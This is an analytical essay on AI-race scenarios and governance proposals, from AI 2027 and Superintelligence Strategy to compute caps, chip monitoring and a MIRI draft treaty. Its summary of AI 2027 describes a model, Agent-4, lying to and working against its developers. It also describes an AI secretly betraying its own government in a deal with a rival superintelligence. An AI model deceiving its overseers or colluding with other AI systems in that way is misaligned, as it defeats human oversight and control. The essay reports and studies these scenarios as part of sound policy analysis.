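*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed story about using a lead to work on safety. In it, an American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of a Chinese company, DeepCent. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on and its AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to slow down.

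Only OpenBrain slows down. It brings in dozens of outside experts, finds that Agent-4 has been lying, shuts it down and builds Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so the American lead shrinks. To protect the lead, the president effectively closes the AI projects of five other American companies in November and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%. The lead is still gone by December, but the extra compute lets OpenBrain slowly pull ahead again. American cyberattacks also slow China's progress by 40%. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the other ending.

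China wants both countries to slow down, and considers going to war if it can't get that. Diplomats discuss switching off chips or monitoring them, but neither government wants to appear to give in, and they agree on nothing. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but can't stop to fix it without falling further behind. In July 2028 the model secretly betrays China in a deal with OpenBrain's superintelligence. The two AIs also draft a public treaty that requires both countries to replace their chips with ones that run only AI that obeys the treaty. The treaty comes three months after superintelligence, too late to delay it. In 2030 China's AI systems help to bring down the Communist Party, and countries join a world government under "obvious U.S. control".

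Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation". They thought OpenBrain was right to slow down in this ending, but they didn't endorse many of the other choices in it and said it relied on optimistic technical assumptions. They called the ending their best guess at how people might "muddle through", and said Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be aiming for something like it.

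### A future without rivals

*The Gentle Singularity*, a June blog post by Altman (2025), mentions no rival company or country. In its picture of the 2030s, people still love their families and swim in lakes, while intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant". Altman suggests developers should first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what people collectively want, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

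This order works only if nobody releases a superintelligence before researchers have solved alignment. Altman doesn't explain who would make the others wait, or whether OpenAI would wait if a competitor didn't. He writes of "the whole industry" as a single "we" that is building "a brain for the world", which leaves out the competition between its companies. He had already thought about that competition in 2015, when he wrote to Musk about getting there before Google.

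### Governments: sabotage and dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a policy on sabotage by a losing rival, which Aschenbrenner had treated as a danger. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. They expect that a country that saw a rival about to gain sole control of superintelligence would hack the rival's project or, in the worst case, bomb its data centers. If every country knows this, none should try for a monopoly. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

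Sabotage is a stronger deterrent than merely resuming a race. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a cheat whose rival noticed in time still got 2, and cheating stopped paying once the chance of detection, *q*, was above one half. If sabotage leaves the cheat with nothing, cheating is worth

$$4(1-q)$$

against 3 for holding back, so a chance of detection above one quarter is enough.

The calculation assumes that the other country would carry out its threat. Bombing the data centers of a nuclear power could start a war, and a government might hesitate until it was too late. Both countries would also need to agree on which projects were intolerable, and a large commercial training run could look like the start of a bid for superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into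 a permanent advantage. That seems right, and it makes sabotage likely, but sabotage could still start a war.

CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists the strategy's two other parts as nonproliferation and competitiveness. Governments would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors while building up their own supplies of AI chips and drones. The strategy might delay superintelligence for everyone, but through fear of attack rather than any agreement or law. The race would continue below the point at which a rival would attack.

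The Trump administration's plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, has no such limit. Its goal is "global dominance" in AI. It proposes to remove regulations that hinder developers, speed up the construction of data centers and power supplies, sell American AI to allies and tighten export controls on adversaries. To address some of the risks, government experts would test leading models for dangers to national security, and agencies would fund research into how AI systems work and how to control them, but these measures would at most regulate the race. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead partly so that developers can take more care, whereas the plan contains no proposal to slow down once the United States is safely ahead.

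The table gives each document's answers to the four questions, with a verdict and a few of its own words as evidence.

| Document | Are rivals' speeds fixed? | Must one side stay ahead? | Does a capability arrive later for all? | What if someone defects? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Largely, until America has nearly won | Yes | No | A treaty would collapse | Race kept and won: "the United States must win" |
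| *Machines of Loving Grace* | No, export controls can slow adversaries | Yes | No | No answer | Race kept and won: "democracies have the upper hand" |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | No, cyberattacks slow China | Yes | Not by agreement | New chips enforce a treaty, after superintelligence | Race kept and won: "the U.S. must prevail" |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | No answer | No | No | No answer | Race left out without explanation: "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" |
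| *The Adolescence of Technology* | No, export controls can slow autocracies | Yes | No | Nobody could enforce a halt | Race kept and won: a halt is "fundamentally untenable" |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | No, threats can slow them | No, nobody should have a monopoly | Perhaps, through fear | Sabotage | Race kept and regulated, by threats: "preventive sabotage" |
| US AI Action Plan | No, export controls can slow adversaries | Yes | No | No answer | Race kept and won: "global dominance" |

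Few of these authors think a rival's speed is completely fixed. Most would slow China by withholding chips or attacking its projects, and the only method they rule out is an agreement to slow down. Between them, they give four reasons for keeping the race in their scenarios: rivals will not stop, delay leads to deaths, the leader can use its lead to work on safety, and a scenario has to be believable.

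### Rivals will not stop

Opponents of AI legislation in the United States often argued that if Americans slowed down, China would jump ahead. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that this was "absolutely correct". His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives three reasons for thinking a halt impossible, in a passage reproduced in LessWrong's discussion of the essay. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computation. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. And he couldn't see how to persuade those countries to stop, since AI is so valuable and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt.

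Even with a simple recipe, a country still needs the computation, and the export controls Amodei supports depend on this. If withholding chips can slow China, inspectors who count chips might also be able to confirm that China and the United States have both slowed down. Counting chips would be harder than refusing to sell them, since China would have to let the inspectors in. But the lack of enforcement that Amodei describes is partly due to a lack of work on it, which governments could change.

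The LessWrong discussion raises another difficulty. Amodei criticises people who are sure AI will turn against humanity for mistaking a vague argument about incentives for proof. But his own confidence that countries can't cooperate also comes from a general argument about incentives, and whether countries will cooperate may be about as hard to predict as whether AI will turn against humanity.

Aschenbrenner has a better argument, part of it in a footnote. He writes that the arms control of the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built some more would gain little. An agreement to have no warheads at all would be unstable, because the first country to build a few would dominate the rest. He expects an AI agreement to have the same weakness if a lead of a few months is enough to win. This is a strong reason to doubt any agreement under which a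 cheat could gain a decisive lead before inspectors noticed, but not a reason to doubt all agreements. Aschenbrenner cites the Washington Naval Treaty as destabilizing, but it did slow the battleship race. He also points to the poor record of climate treaties and leaves out the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, although CFCs were much easier to replace than fossil fuels or AI.

In *AI 2027*, China is behind in August 2027 and has every reason to want arms control, but its approaches to American diplomats "lead nowhere". In December it wants a mutual slowdown and doesn't get one. The Americans keep racing because they believe that China won't stop, even though China has asked them to. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of what China's real leaders want, but it illustrates how "rivals will not stop" can conflate two claims. China probably wouldn't stop alone, but that doesn't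 settle whether it would stop if the United States did too, and let inspectors check.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world described in *Situational Awareness* more likely. It draws on the international relations scholar Nathan Sears, who found that twentieth-century governments repeatedly failed to deal with threats to everyone because they preferred to treat them as threats to their own nation. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a similar warning in 2018. This criticism applies less to Aschenbrenner's advice on security, since protecting models from theft would make sense either in a race or under an agreement.

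Some of these writers also stood to gain if people believed the race was unstoppable. Lawfare reported that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. Critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Amodei addressed his own position in *Machines of Loving Grace*, writing that Anthropic talked mostly about risks partly because companies that advertise AI's benefits can sound like propagandists, and that too much "talking your book" was bad for the soul.

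This is a fair answer to critics who say he exaggerates the benefits, but it doesn't address the possibility that believing the race is unstoppable is convenient for anyone who wants to keep running an AI company. Quartz read his 2026 essay as showing that the prize is too great for anyone inside the race to be trusted to slow it down. If so, people outside it should probably set the pace. Amodei and Aschenbrenner could still be right about China, but these concerns are a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

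### Delay costs lives

Altman notes in *The Gentle Singularity* that "People still die of disease", and Amodei expects AI to prevent many of those deaths. Neither estimates how many more people would die if AI were delayed. For a rough upper limit, suppose that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, so a six-month delay would mean about 30 million more deaths, or nearly 0.4% of everyone alive.

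On that extreme assumption, the delay would still save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If that chance were 5%, the low end of the range Grace reported, safety researchers would have to remove about a twelfth of the danger in those six months. That seems a modest target, but nobody can be sure they would meet it.

A long delay is harder to justify in this way. Postponing superintelligence by ten years could lead to up to 600 million deaths, or 7.5% of the population, which is more than eliminating a 5% risk could save. But the actual toll would be much lower, for reasons Amodei himself gives. Clinical trials take time, cells grow at a fixed speed, and people may refuse treatments that work. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years, so many patients would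 die waiting even without a slowdown. Doctors and biologists could also keep using existing AI during the delay. This is therefore a good argument against delaying for no purpose, or for longer than safety requires, but it doesn't justify racing, because a government could reduce deaths sooner by speeding up clinical trials and the distribution of medicines while it slowed the development of superintelligence.

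### A lead can be spent on safety

Suppose that a country is *L* months ahead and stops development for *P* months, while its rival continues at a fraction *r* of its usual speed. The lead that remains is

$$L - rP$$

The table applies this to Aschenbrenner's six-month stop. The last column assumes the leader slows its rival by 40%, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, so *r* is 0.6.

| Lead at the start | After six months, rival at full speed | After six months, rival slowed by 40% |
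|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months ahead | 20.4 months ahead |
| 6 months | Level | 2.4 months ahead |
| 2 months | 4 months behind | 1.6 months behind |
| 1 month | 5 months behind | 2.6 months behind |

Aschenbrenner is right that a two-year lead is very different from a two-month lead. At the late-2026 rate, a two-year lead would mean time horizons about a hundred times as long as the rival's, while a two-month lead would make them only about one and a half times as long. Slowing to half speed gives developers no more extra time in total than stopping, because the lead lasts twice as long but they gain only half as much extra time each month.

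*AI 2027* fits the formula quite well. OpenBrain begins to slow down in October with a two-month lead, and has lost it by December. Superintelligence arrives four months later than it would have without the slowdown, so the original lead covers only about half of the delay. The rest depends on taking other American companies' compute and attacking DeepCent. OpenBrain's researchers ask for more time in April 2028 but don't get it, because China is close behind again.

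A national lead may also be of little use to the country's leading company. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), AI Futures Project's variant of the story, two other American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain. If OpenBrain alone stopped, one of them would overtake it after a month, however far behind China was. The government would have to slow every American developer to use the whole American lead for safety, so even this argument for racing China requires a way to slow development at home. *AI 2027* solves the problem by having the president shut down the competitors.

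Theft could remove the lead without warning. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought American AI companies had such poor security that China could easily steal their models, and in *AI 2027* China does steal one. If the American government wasn't sure whether a theft had happened, it wouldn't know how many months of lead it had left.

The leader may also be unwilling to give up a lead of a few months if that lead could decide who rules the world. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a narrow lead takes fewer precautions the more it dreads a rival's victory. Aschenbrenner writes that the survival of freedom and democracy is at stake. The more people he persuades of this, the harder it will be for an American president to pause AI development for six months.

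A large and secure lead would still be safer than a narrow one. If no agreement is possible, that is a good reason to protect American models from theft and to withhold chips from China. But the lead allows only one delay of limited length, and nobody knows beforehand whether six months will be enough.

### A scenario has to be believable

Kokotajlo and his co-authors were trying to predict what would happen, and they didn't expect governments to agree on a slowdown in time. In their story, the technical means of checking an agreement are nearly ready by December 2027, and politics is the main obstacle. That was a reasonable forecast in April 2025. But the ending isn't likely even without a treaty, because it requires researchers to work out how to align a superintelligence within about six months, and the few people who control it to allow a mostly fair election. A treaty before superintelligence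 may be no less plausible than these, and it would make the researchers' task easier by giving them more time.

Readers can also take a forecast as advice. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote in a footnote that they hoped their scenario would not come true. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* complains that people still took it as a recommendation, and as a warning more about competition with China than about unsafe AI. US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

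A forecast has to include the choices its author thinks people will probably make, even foolish ones, while a plan can depend on people choosing differently, as long as it is possible. Aschenbrenner and Amodei were writing plans. Both treated a treaty as unrealistic but asked for other things that seemed unlikely, such as a superpower accepting permanent inferiority in return for a share of the benefits. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario that assumes the government does what they advise. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described it as "not a prediction" but "a recommendation".

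## 2024 to 2025: Futures and proposals that drop the race

Before Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved from forecasting to making recommendations, other writers had published accounts of futures without a race to superintelligence. Some described a world in which people had built something other than superintelligence, or in which a country would gain little by winning the race. Others drafted rules to stop the race, including a limit on the number of chips a company could keep in a building without inspectors.

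### Futures in which nobody needs to win

In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, published two scenarios for 2035 called AI Pathways. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes them as "not predictions or endorsements", and a Future of Life Institute podcast introduced them as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI".

In the Tool AI pathway, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little freedom to act on their own, and these systems deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. In its announcement, Foresight Institute asks what would happen "if we focus on scaling such systems". Like Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, the announcement uses "we" without accounting for competition between developers. A company whose AI could run a whole project would have an advantage over one whose AI had to wait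 for a person at every step, and the announcement names no law or agreement that would stop a company from building the more autonomous system. A member of the project later commented that people mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would give society time to prepare for AGI. In that case, everyone able to build AGI would have to keep holding off while better tools made it easier to build.

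The second pathway is d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. It develops an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who wants people to speed up protective technologies in particular. This future doesn't need everyone to give up general, autonomous AI. It assumes that defences would stop anyone who used such a system to attack or dominate others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives two reasons for doubt. Some attacks, perhaps biological ones, may be far cheaper than any defence. Even if engineers could eventually secure all critical software, AI capable of attacking it might arrive before they had finished.

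Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that there is no decisive lead to win. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise them around it. They treat inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate stages, and they expect adoption to be slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. If so, being first with a better model would bring an ordinary commercial advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that some people will want ever more autonomous systems, but they expect customers and regulators to insist on control. They want governments to regulate how people use AI, sector by sector, and to make society more resilient to accidents and attacks. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although that is where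 governments most fear a decisive lead.

Naam's estimate that AI does much less in real work than benchmarks suggest somewhat supports their view. METR thinks AI has helped to double the rate of progress at Anthropic, which is evidence against it. Hospitals and courts may take years to adopt a new model, but the company that trained it can use it for research the same day. If this research use is enough to widen a lead, slow adoption elsewhere won't prevent it.

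### Caps, liability and licences

*Keep the Future Human*, an essay that Anthony Aguirre first posted in 2023 and revised in March 2025, proposes stopping some kinds of AI and keeping the rest. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, was highly intelligent but only at Go. Under his plan, companies could keep building systems like these, and could combine two of the three properties under closer supervision, but could not combine all three.

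The chapter *How to not build AGI* sets out the mechanism in four parts:

1. Developers would report how much computation they used for each large model. The reporting line would be 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are a computer's basic calculations, or a running speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. That speed takes about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
2. Governments would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed of any system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A system running at top speed would use up the whole allowance in about 116 days.
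3. Anyone who built or ran a system with all three dangerous properties would be liable for the harm it did, even without negligence, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could escape this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Judges could also order a company to stop training.
4. Regulators would license systems in tiers. At the top tier, a developer would have to give numerical guarantees of safety before it started building.

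The chips would help enforce the caps. An AI chip can contain a secret cryptographic key and work only if an outside "governor" keeps renewing its permission. The governor can also check where the chip is by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light. Several governors could share this power so that no single government held it. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines that print them. This would make the controls easier to impose, but China is building its own supply chain, and its government would have to install the same controls.

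Aguirre thinks the United States and China must each decide that they don't want superintelligence. As in the stag hunt, each would then need assurance that the other wasn't building it, which an agreement would provide. Keep the Future Human proposes that the United States start by pausing training above 10²⁷ FLOP, a pause it could lift if other countries refused to follow. An international agency would later set the limit and could lower it as algorithms improved.

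The cap was higher than the computation used for any model at the time, so developers could have kept racing until they reached it. Aguirre concedes that a cap this high probably wouldn't prevent an AGI capable of serious harm, so liability and licensing would have to. Liability can take effect faster than new regulation, since the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to come into force. But liability deters only executives who think their system might fail and whom a court can reach. Neither condition would hold for a government's secret project.

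### One project instead of several

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that ControlAI published in October 2024, relies more on outright bans. The first of its three phases is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would immediately ban AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the computers it runs on, and systems whose behaviour nobody can predict or limit. Developers would need licences to train models above a certain size. National regulators could halt a training run, revoke a licence or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company. In the second phase, new international institutions would keep rivalry between countries from breaking down this system of controls. In the third, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

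The order of the phases is a weakness because each government would have to restrict its own companies in the first phase, before the second had created the institutions to check whether rivals were doing the same. Governments could negotiate both phases at once, and would probably insist on it. Aguirre endorses the plan but thinks it would take even more political will than his own proposal would, partly because it would send all frontier development through one international body.

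That last idea is older than the plan. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that only one secure laboratory in the world, the *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, should be allowed to train AI using more than a set amount of computation. Member countries would share the benefits, and governments would immediately restrict all other advanced AI development, ending the race by bringing the competitors into one project.

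Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, suggested a more commercial model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat, an international organisation founded by the United States and its partners in 1964, built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries invested in it and voted in proportion to their shares. The United States held about 61% at the start, so it could share the project without giving up its leading role. An American president might find a similar arrangement for AGI easier to accept than a laboratory in which every country had an equal say.

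The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. An AI project modeled on Intelsat might likewise unite the United States and its allies while China kept developing AI alone, which would make the project the coalition that Amodei hopes will win. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also recommends an American-led partnership of allies as one of its institutions. A merger that included China would remove the reason to hurry, but the project could still reach superintelligence sooner than any member would have alone, because it would pool everyone's chips and researchers. To prevent that, the members would have to agree to go slowly.

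### From a call for prohibition to a draft treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and the right. In a poll released with the statement, about two in three American adults said that nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

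Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had worked in the Trump White House, objected that the statement didn't explain how a ban would work and that a ban would be very hard to carry out. Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of shared aims can motivate people to work out the details. A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provided such details. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. It is unusually complete compared with earlier draft agreements, which include *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

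The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. Each member would limit training as follows. The last column shows how long a training run would take on 16 H100 chips, assuming they run at half their top speed at the low numerical precision developers often use.

| Computation for a training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
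| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and developers may use only listed techniques | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | More than two years |

Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the upper limit by mid-2025. Under the proposal, people could keep using them, but nobody could train one further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The MIRI researchers set the upper limit a thousand times lower than Aguirre's cap because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, and they want a wide safety margin.

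Any group of more than 16 chips, worth about $500,000 or more in 2025, would have to go into a declared and monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find them all. Companies would still own their chips and could use them to run existing models. Inspectors would monitor the sites with cameras and power meters, and could rerun a sample of the work to check that a company had described it truthfully. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Eventually the chips might have built-in monitoring, but the researchers expect secure technology for that to take two to five years to develop. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to their destination.

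The MIRI draft would also restrict research. Members would have to control or ban work on more efficient training methods for general AI, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips, while allowing research on particular applications such as drug discovery. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Informants would be protected from retaliation and offered asylum. The draft concedes that a small group using ordinary computers might escape notice, which was also the problem with banning biological weapons research.

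Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb it. Members would have to state publicly their targets and what would make them stop, and they could not annex territory. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. On paper, this deals with the problem of notice periods better than the nuclear treaties did.

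The halt could last for decades. The conditions for ending it might include years of success in safety research and wide agreement that the field's methods would work on superintelligence. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that governments lack the will to sign such a treaty now, and suggest starting with hotlines and information sharing.

One clause could undermine the rest of the treaty, because it lets inspectors visit a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice only if the coalition's executive council agrees unanimously. The council's first two members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself, as the Soviet Union wanted to be able to do under the Baruch Plan. Permanent inspectors would remain at declared sites, and the treaty would allow both countries to keep spying on each other, but a hidden site in either country could not be formally inspected without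 that country's consent.

The table applies the four questions to these futures and proposals. All of those that end the race require the United States and China to agree.

| Future or proposal | Are rivals' speeds fixed? | Must one side stay ahead? | Does a capability arrive later for all? | What if someone defects? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute, Tool AI | No | No | Yes, by choice | No answer | Race left out without explanation |
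| Foresight Institute, d/acc | No answer | No | No | Defences limit the harm | Race left out without explanation |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | No answer, since speed matters little | No | No | There is no agreement to break | Race kept and regulated, as ordinary competition |
| *Keep the Future Human* | No | No | Yes, above 10²⁷ FLOP | Chips lose permission to run, or the United States resumes | Race ended by a stated mechanism |
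| *A Narrow Path* | No | No | Yes, for 20 years | International institutions respond, from the second phase | Race ended by a stated mechanism |
| Intelsat for AI | No, for members | Yes, if China stays out | Only if members choose to go slowly | Depends on who has joined | Race kept and won, unless China joins |
| October 2025 statement | No | No | Yes | No answer | Race left out without explanation, as an aim without a plan |
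| The MIRI draft | No | No | Yes, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Sanctions, then force | Race ended by a stated mechanism |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty. It would require audits of all development above a compute threshold, and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause work if the risks were unacceptable. Developers would keep racing until the institutes ordered a pause.

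### Better algorithms shrink the forbidden cluster

Every one of these caps limits computation, and researchers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, the capability that now takes a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would soon be within reach of 16 unmonitored chips:

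| Years from now | Computation needed | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 9 days |

The two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, so it would take

$$\log_3(100) \approx 4.2$$

years for a run that needs no approval to match one that the treaty now forbids. A single discovery could use up much of that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation by itself.

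This is why the MIRI draft restricts research. For the thresholds to last 20 years, the restrictions would have to slow algorithmic progress to roughly a fifth of its usual pace, so that the computation needed fell by a factor of only about 1.26 a year. The coalition could lower the thresholds instead, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the researchers consider unacceptable. The thresholds may last longer than the table suggests, because a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 was not dangerous. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, but if it took 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, an unapproved run could not produce it for more than ten years.

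A newer problem is AI that does the research itself. In August 2025, MIRI researchers judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so the treaty could let people keep running them. They warned that if models became capable enough, inspectors would also have to check what people used them for, which would be more intrusive and might be impossible. METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic suggests that models have reached that point or are close to it. Interviews, which inspectors can conduct with 5,000 researchers, wouldn't work for thousands of copies of a model developing algorithms in a data center. A treaty written now would need stricter rules on the use of existing models than the 2025 draft contains.

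### Enforcement could mean war

The MIRI researchers decided to let countries keep AI chips because the chips are useful, but keeping them shortens the breakout time. On the same assumptions as before, a country that expelled the inspectors from a data center with 100,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, one of 10²⁶ in 12 days and one of 10²⁷ in about four months. If nations had destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need ten years or more to rebuild.

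Other members might therefore have only days or weeks to respond. The MIRI draft cites precedents for using force, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. It argues that a threat deters better when everyone knows exactly what would trigger it. The draft improves on the unwritten threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* because it treats any unauthorised run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence.

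But Iran had no nuclear weapons. Bombing a data center in China or the United States could start a nuclear war even if the treaty clearly defined a violation, and few generals would be reassured by a signed promise not to retaliate. The threat of force would therefore be credible against small countries but not against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. The researchers mention a less violent option, in which each of the two could permanently shut off the other's chips remotely. This would work faster than sanctions and kill far fewer people than bombing, but each government would have to give its main rival the power to disable much of its economy.

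The agreement would therefore have to depend less on enforcement than on the United States and China both believing that superintelligence would be a disaster for whoever built it. Inspections would reassure each country that the other still believed this. Aguirre makes this belief the first requirement of his plan, and expects it to come from either a great effort at persuasion or a serious accident.

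### Two governments in charge of AI

A decades-long halt would give a great deal of power to whoever ran it. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves, and they would not have to adopt other countries' suggestions. Every medium-sized training run in the world would also need their approval, and they could veto exceptions for useful projects, so a company in Brazil or India might need consent from the governments of its American and Chinese competitors to train a medical model. Military and intelligence sites could receive lighter inspections. At home, officials would keep records of where AI researchers worked, and an authoritarian government could easily use them against its critics.

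The researchers admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they write, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is strong against anyone who would let the race continue, but weaker against someone who wants a halt managed differently. Counting chips doesn't require a council of two, and the draft allows the council to add members. Aguirre's shared keys, which would need the agreement of several governors, could also prevent two governments from running the system for their own benefit. But more governors would mean more vetoes and perhaps slower responses to cheating.

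The treaty would be fairer than the NPT in one respect, because its ban on large training runs would also bind the United States and China, whereas the NPT let the nuclear powers keep their bombs.

### Benefits that arrive later

Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* concedes that cures for many diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". Aguirre expects the loss to be smaller than people fear, because scientists have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and narrow systems that predict the behaviour of molecules or materials need far less computation than his caps allow. He also thinks it is safer to err by waiting, because people could still build AGI later but couldn't undo a catastrophe.

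This argument leaves out the people who die during the halt, who get nothing from an AGI that arrives after it. Under the MIRI draft, the halt might last longer than most elderly people have left to live. On the extreme assumption used earlier, that superintelligence would prevent all deaths from the day it arrived, each year of delay would mean the avoidable deaths of about 0.75% of the people now alive. Eliminating a 10% risk of extinction, the figure the MIRI researchers use when arguing with less worried readers, would then justify waiting about 13 years. Someone who puts the risk at 50% could accept a wait of more than 60 years.

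A longer wait is justified if superintelligence would prevent only some deaths, if existing AI improves medicine in the meantime, or if the lives of future generations count. Only a shorter wait is justified if a halt would reduce the risk without eliminating it. The MIRI researchers think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they designed their treaty to allow a long halt that leaders could end early. The same objection applies more strongly to Plan S, an indefinite halt discussed in *AI 2040*.

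## July 2026: AI 2040: Plan A, a verified deal worked out year by year

Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and their colleagues at AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, calling it the "least bad plan" they knew of. The scenario follows a deal between the United States and China year by year. AI keeps improving under the deal, but superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, which was Larsen's median estimate for a world without a deal. Kokotajlo expected it even sooner. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it mainly assumes the American government makes only good choices while other countries behave realistically, which includes trying to thwart America when they have a reason to.

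Kokotajlo thinks many plans for AI turn out not to work once someone works through the details. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, he recalls that Japanese officers rehearsed the 1942 Battle of Midway as a war game. The player commanding the Americans put their fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The officers dismissed this result because they thought the Americans didn't know about the planned attack. The Americans did know, and won the real battle in much the same way.

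### Five options for a president

In the scenario, AI dominates the presidential election of 2028, and the candidates argue over five plans.

| Plan | What the United States does | What it does about China | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as possible | Tries to stay ahead | Race kept and won |
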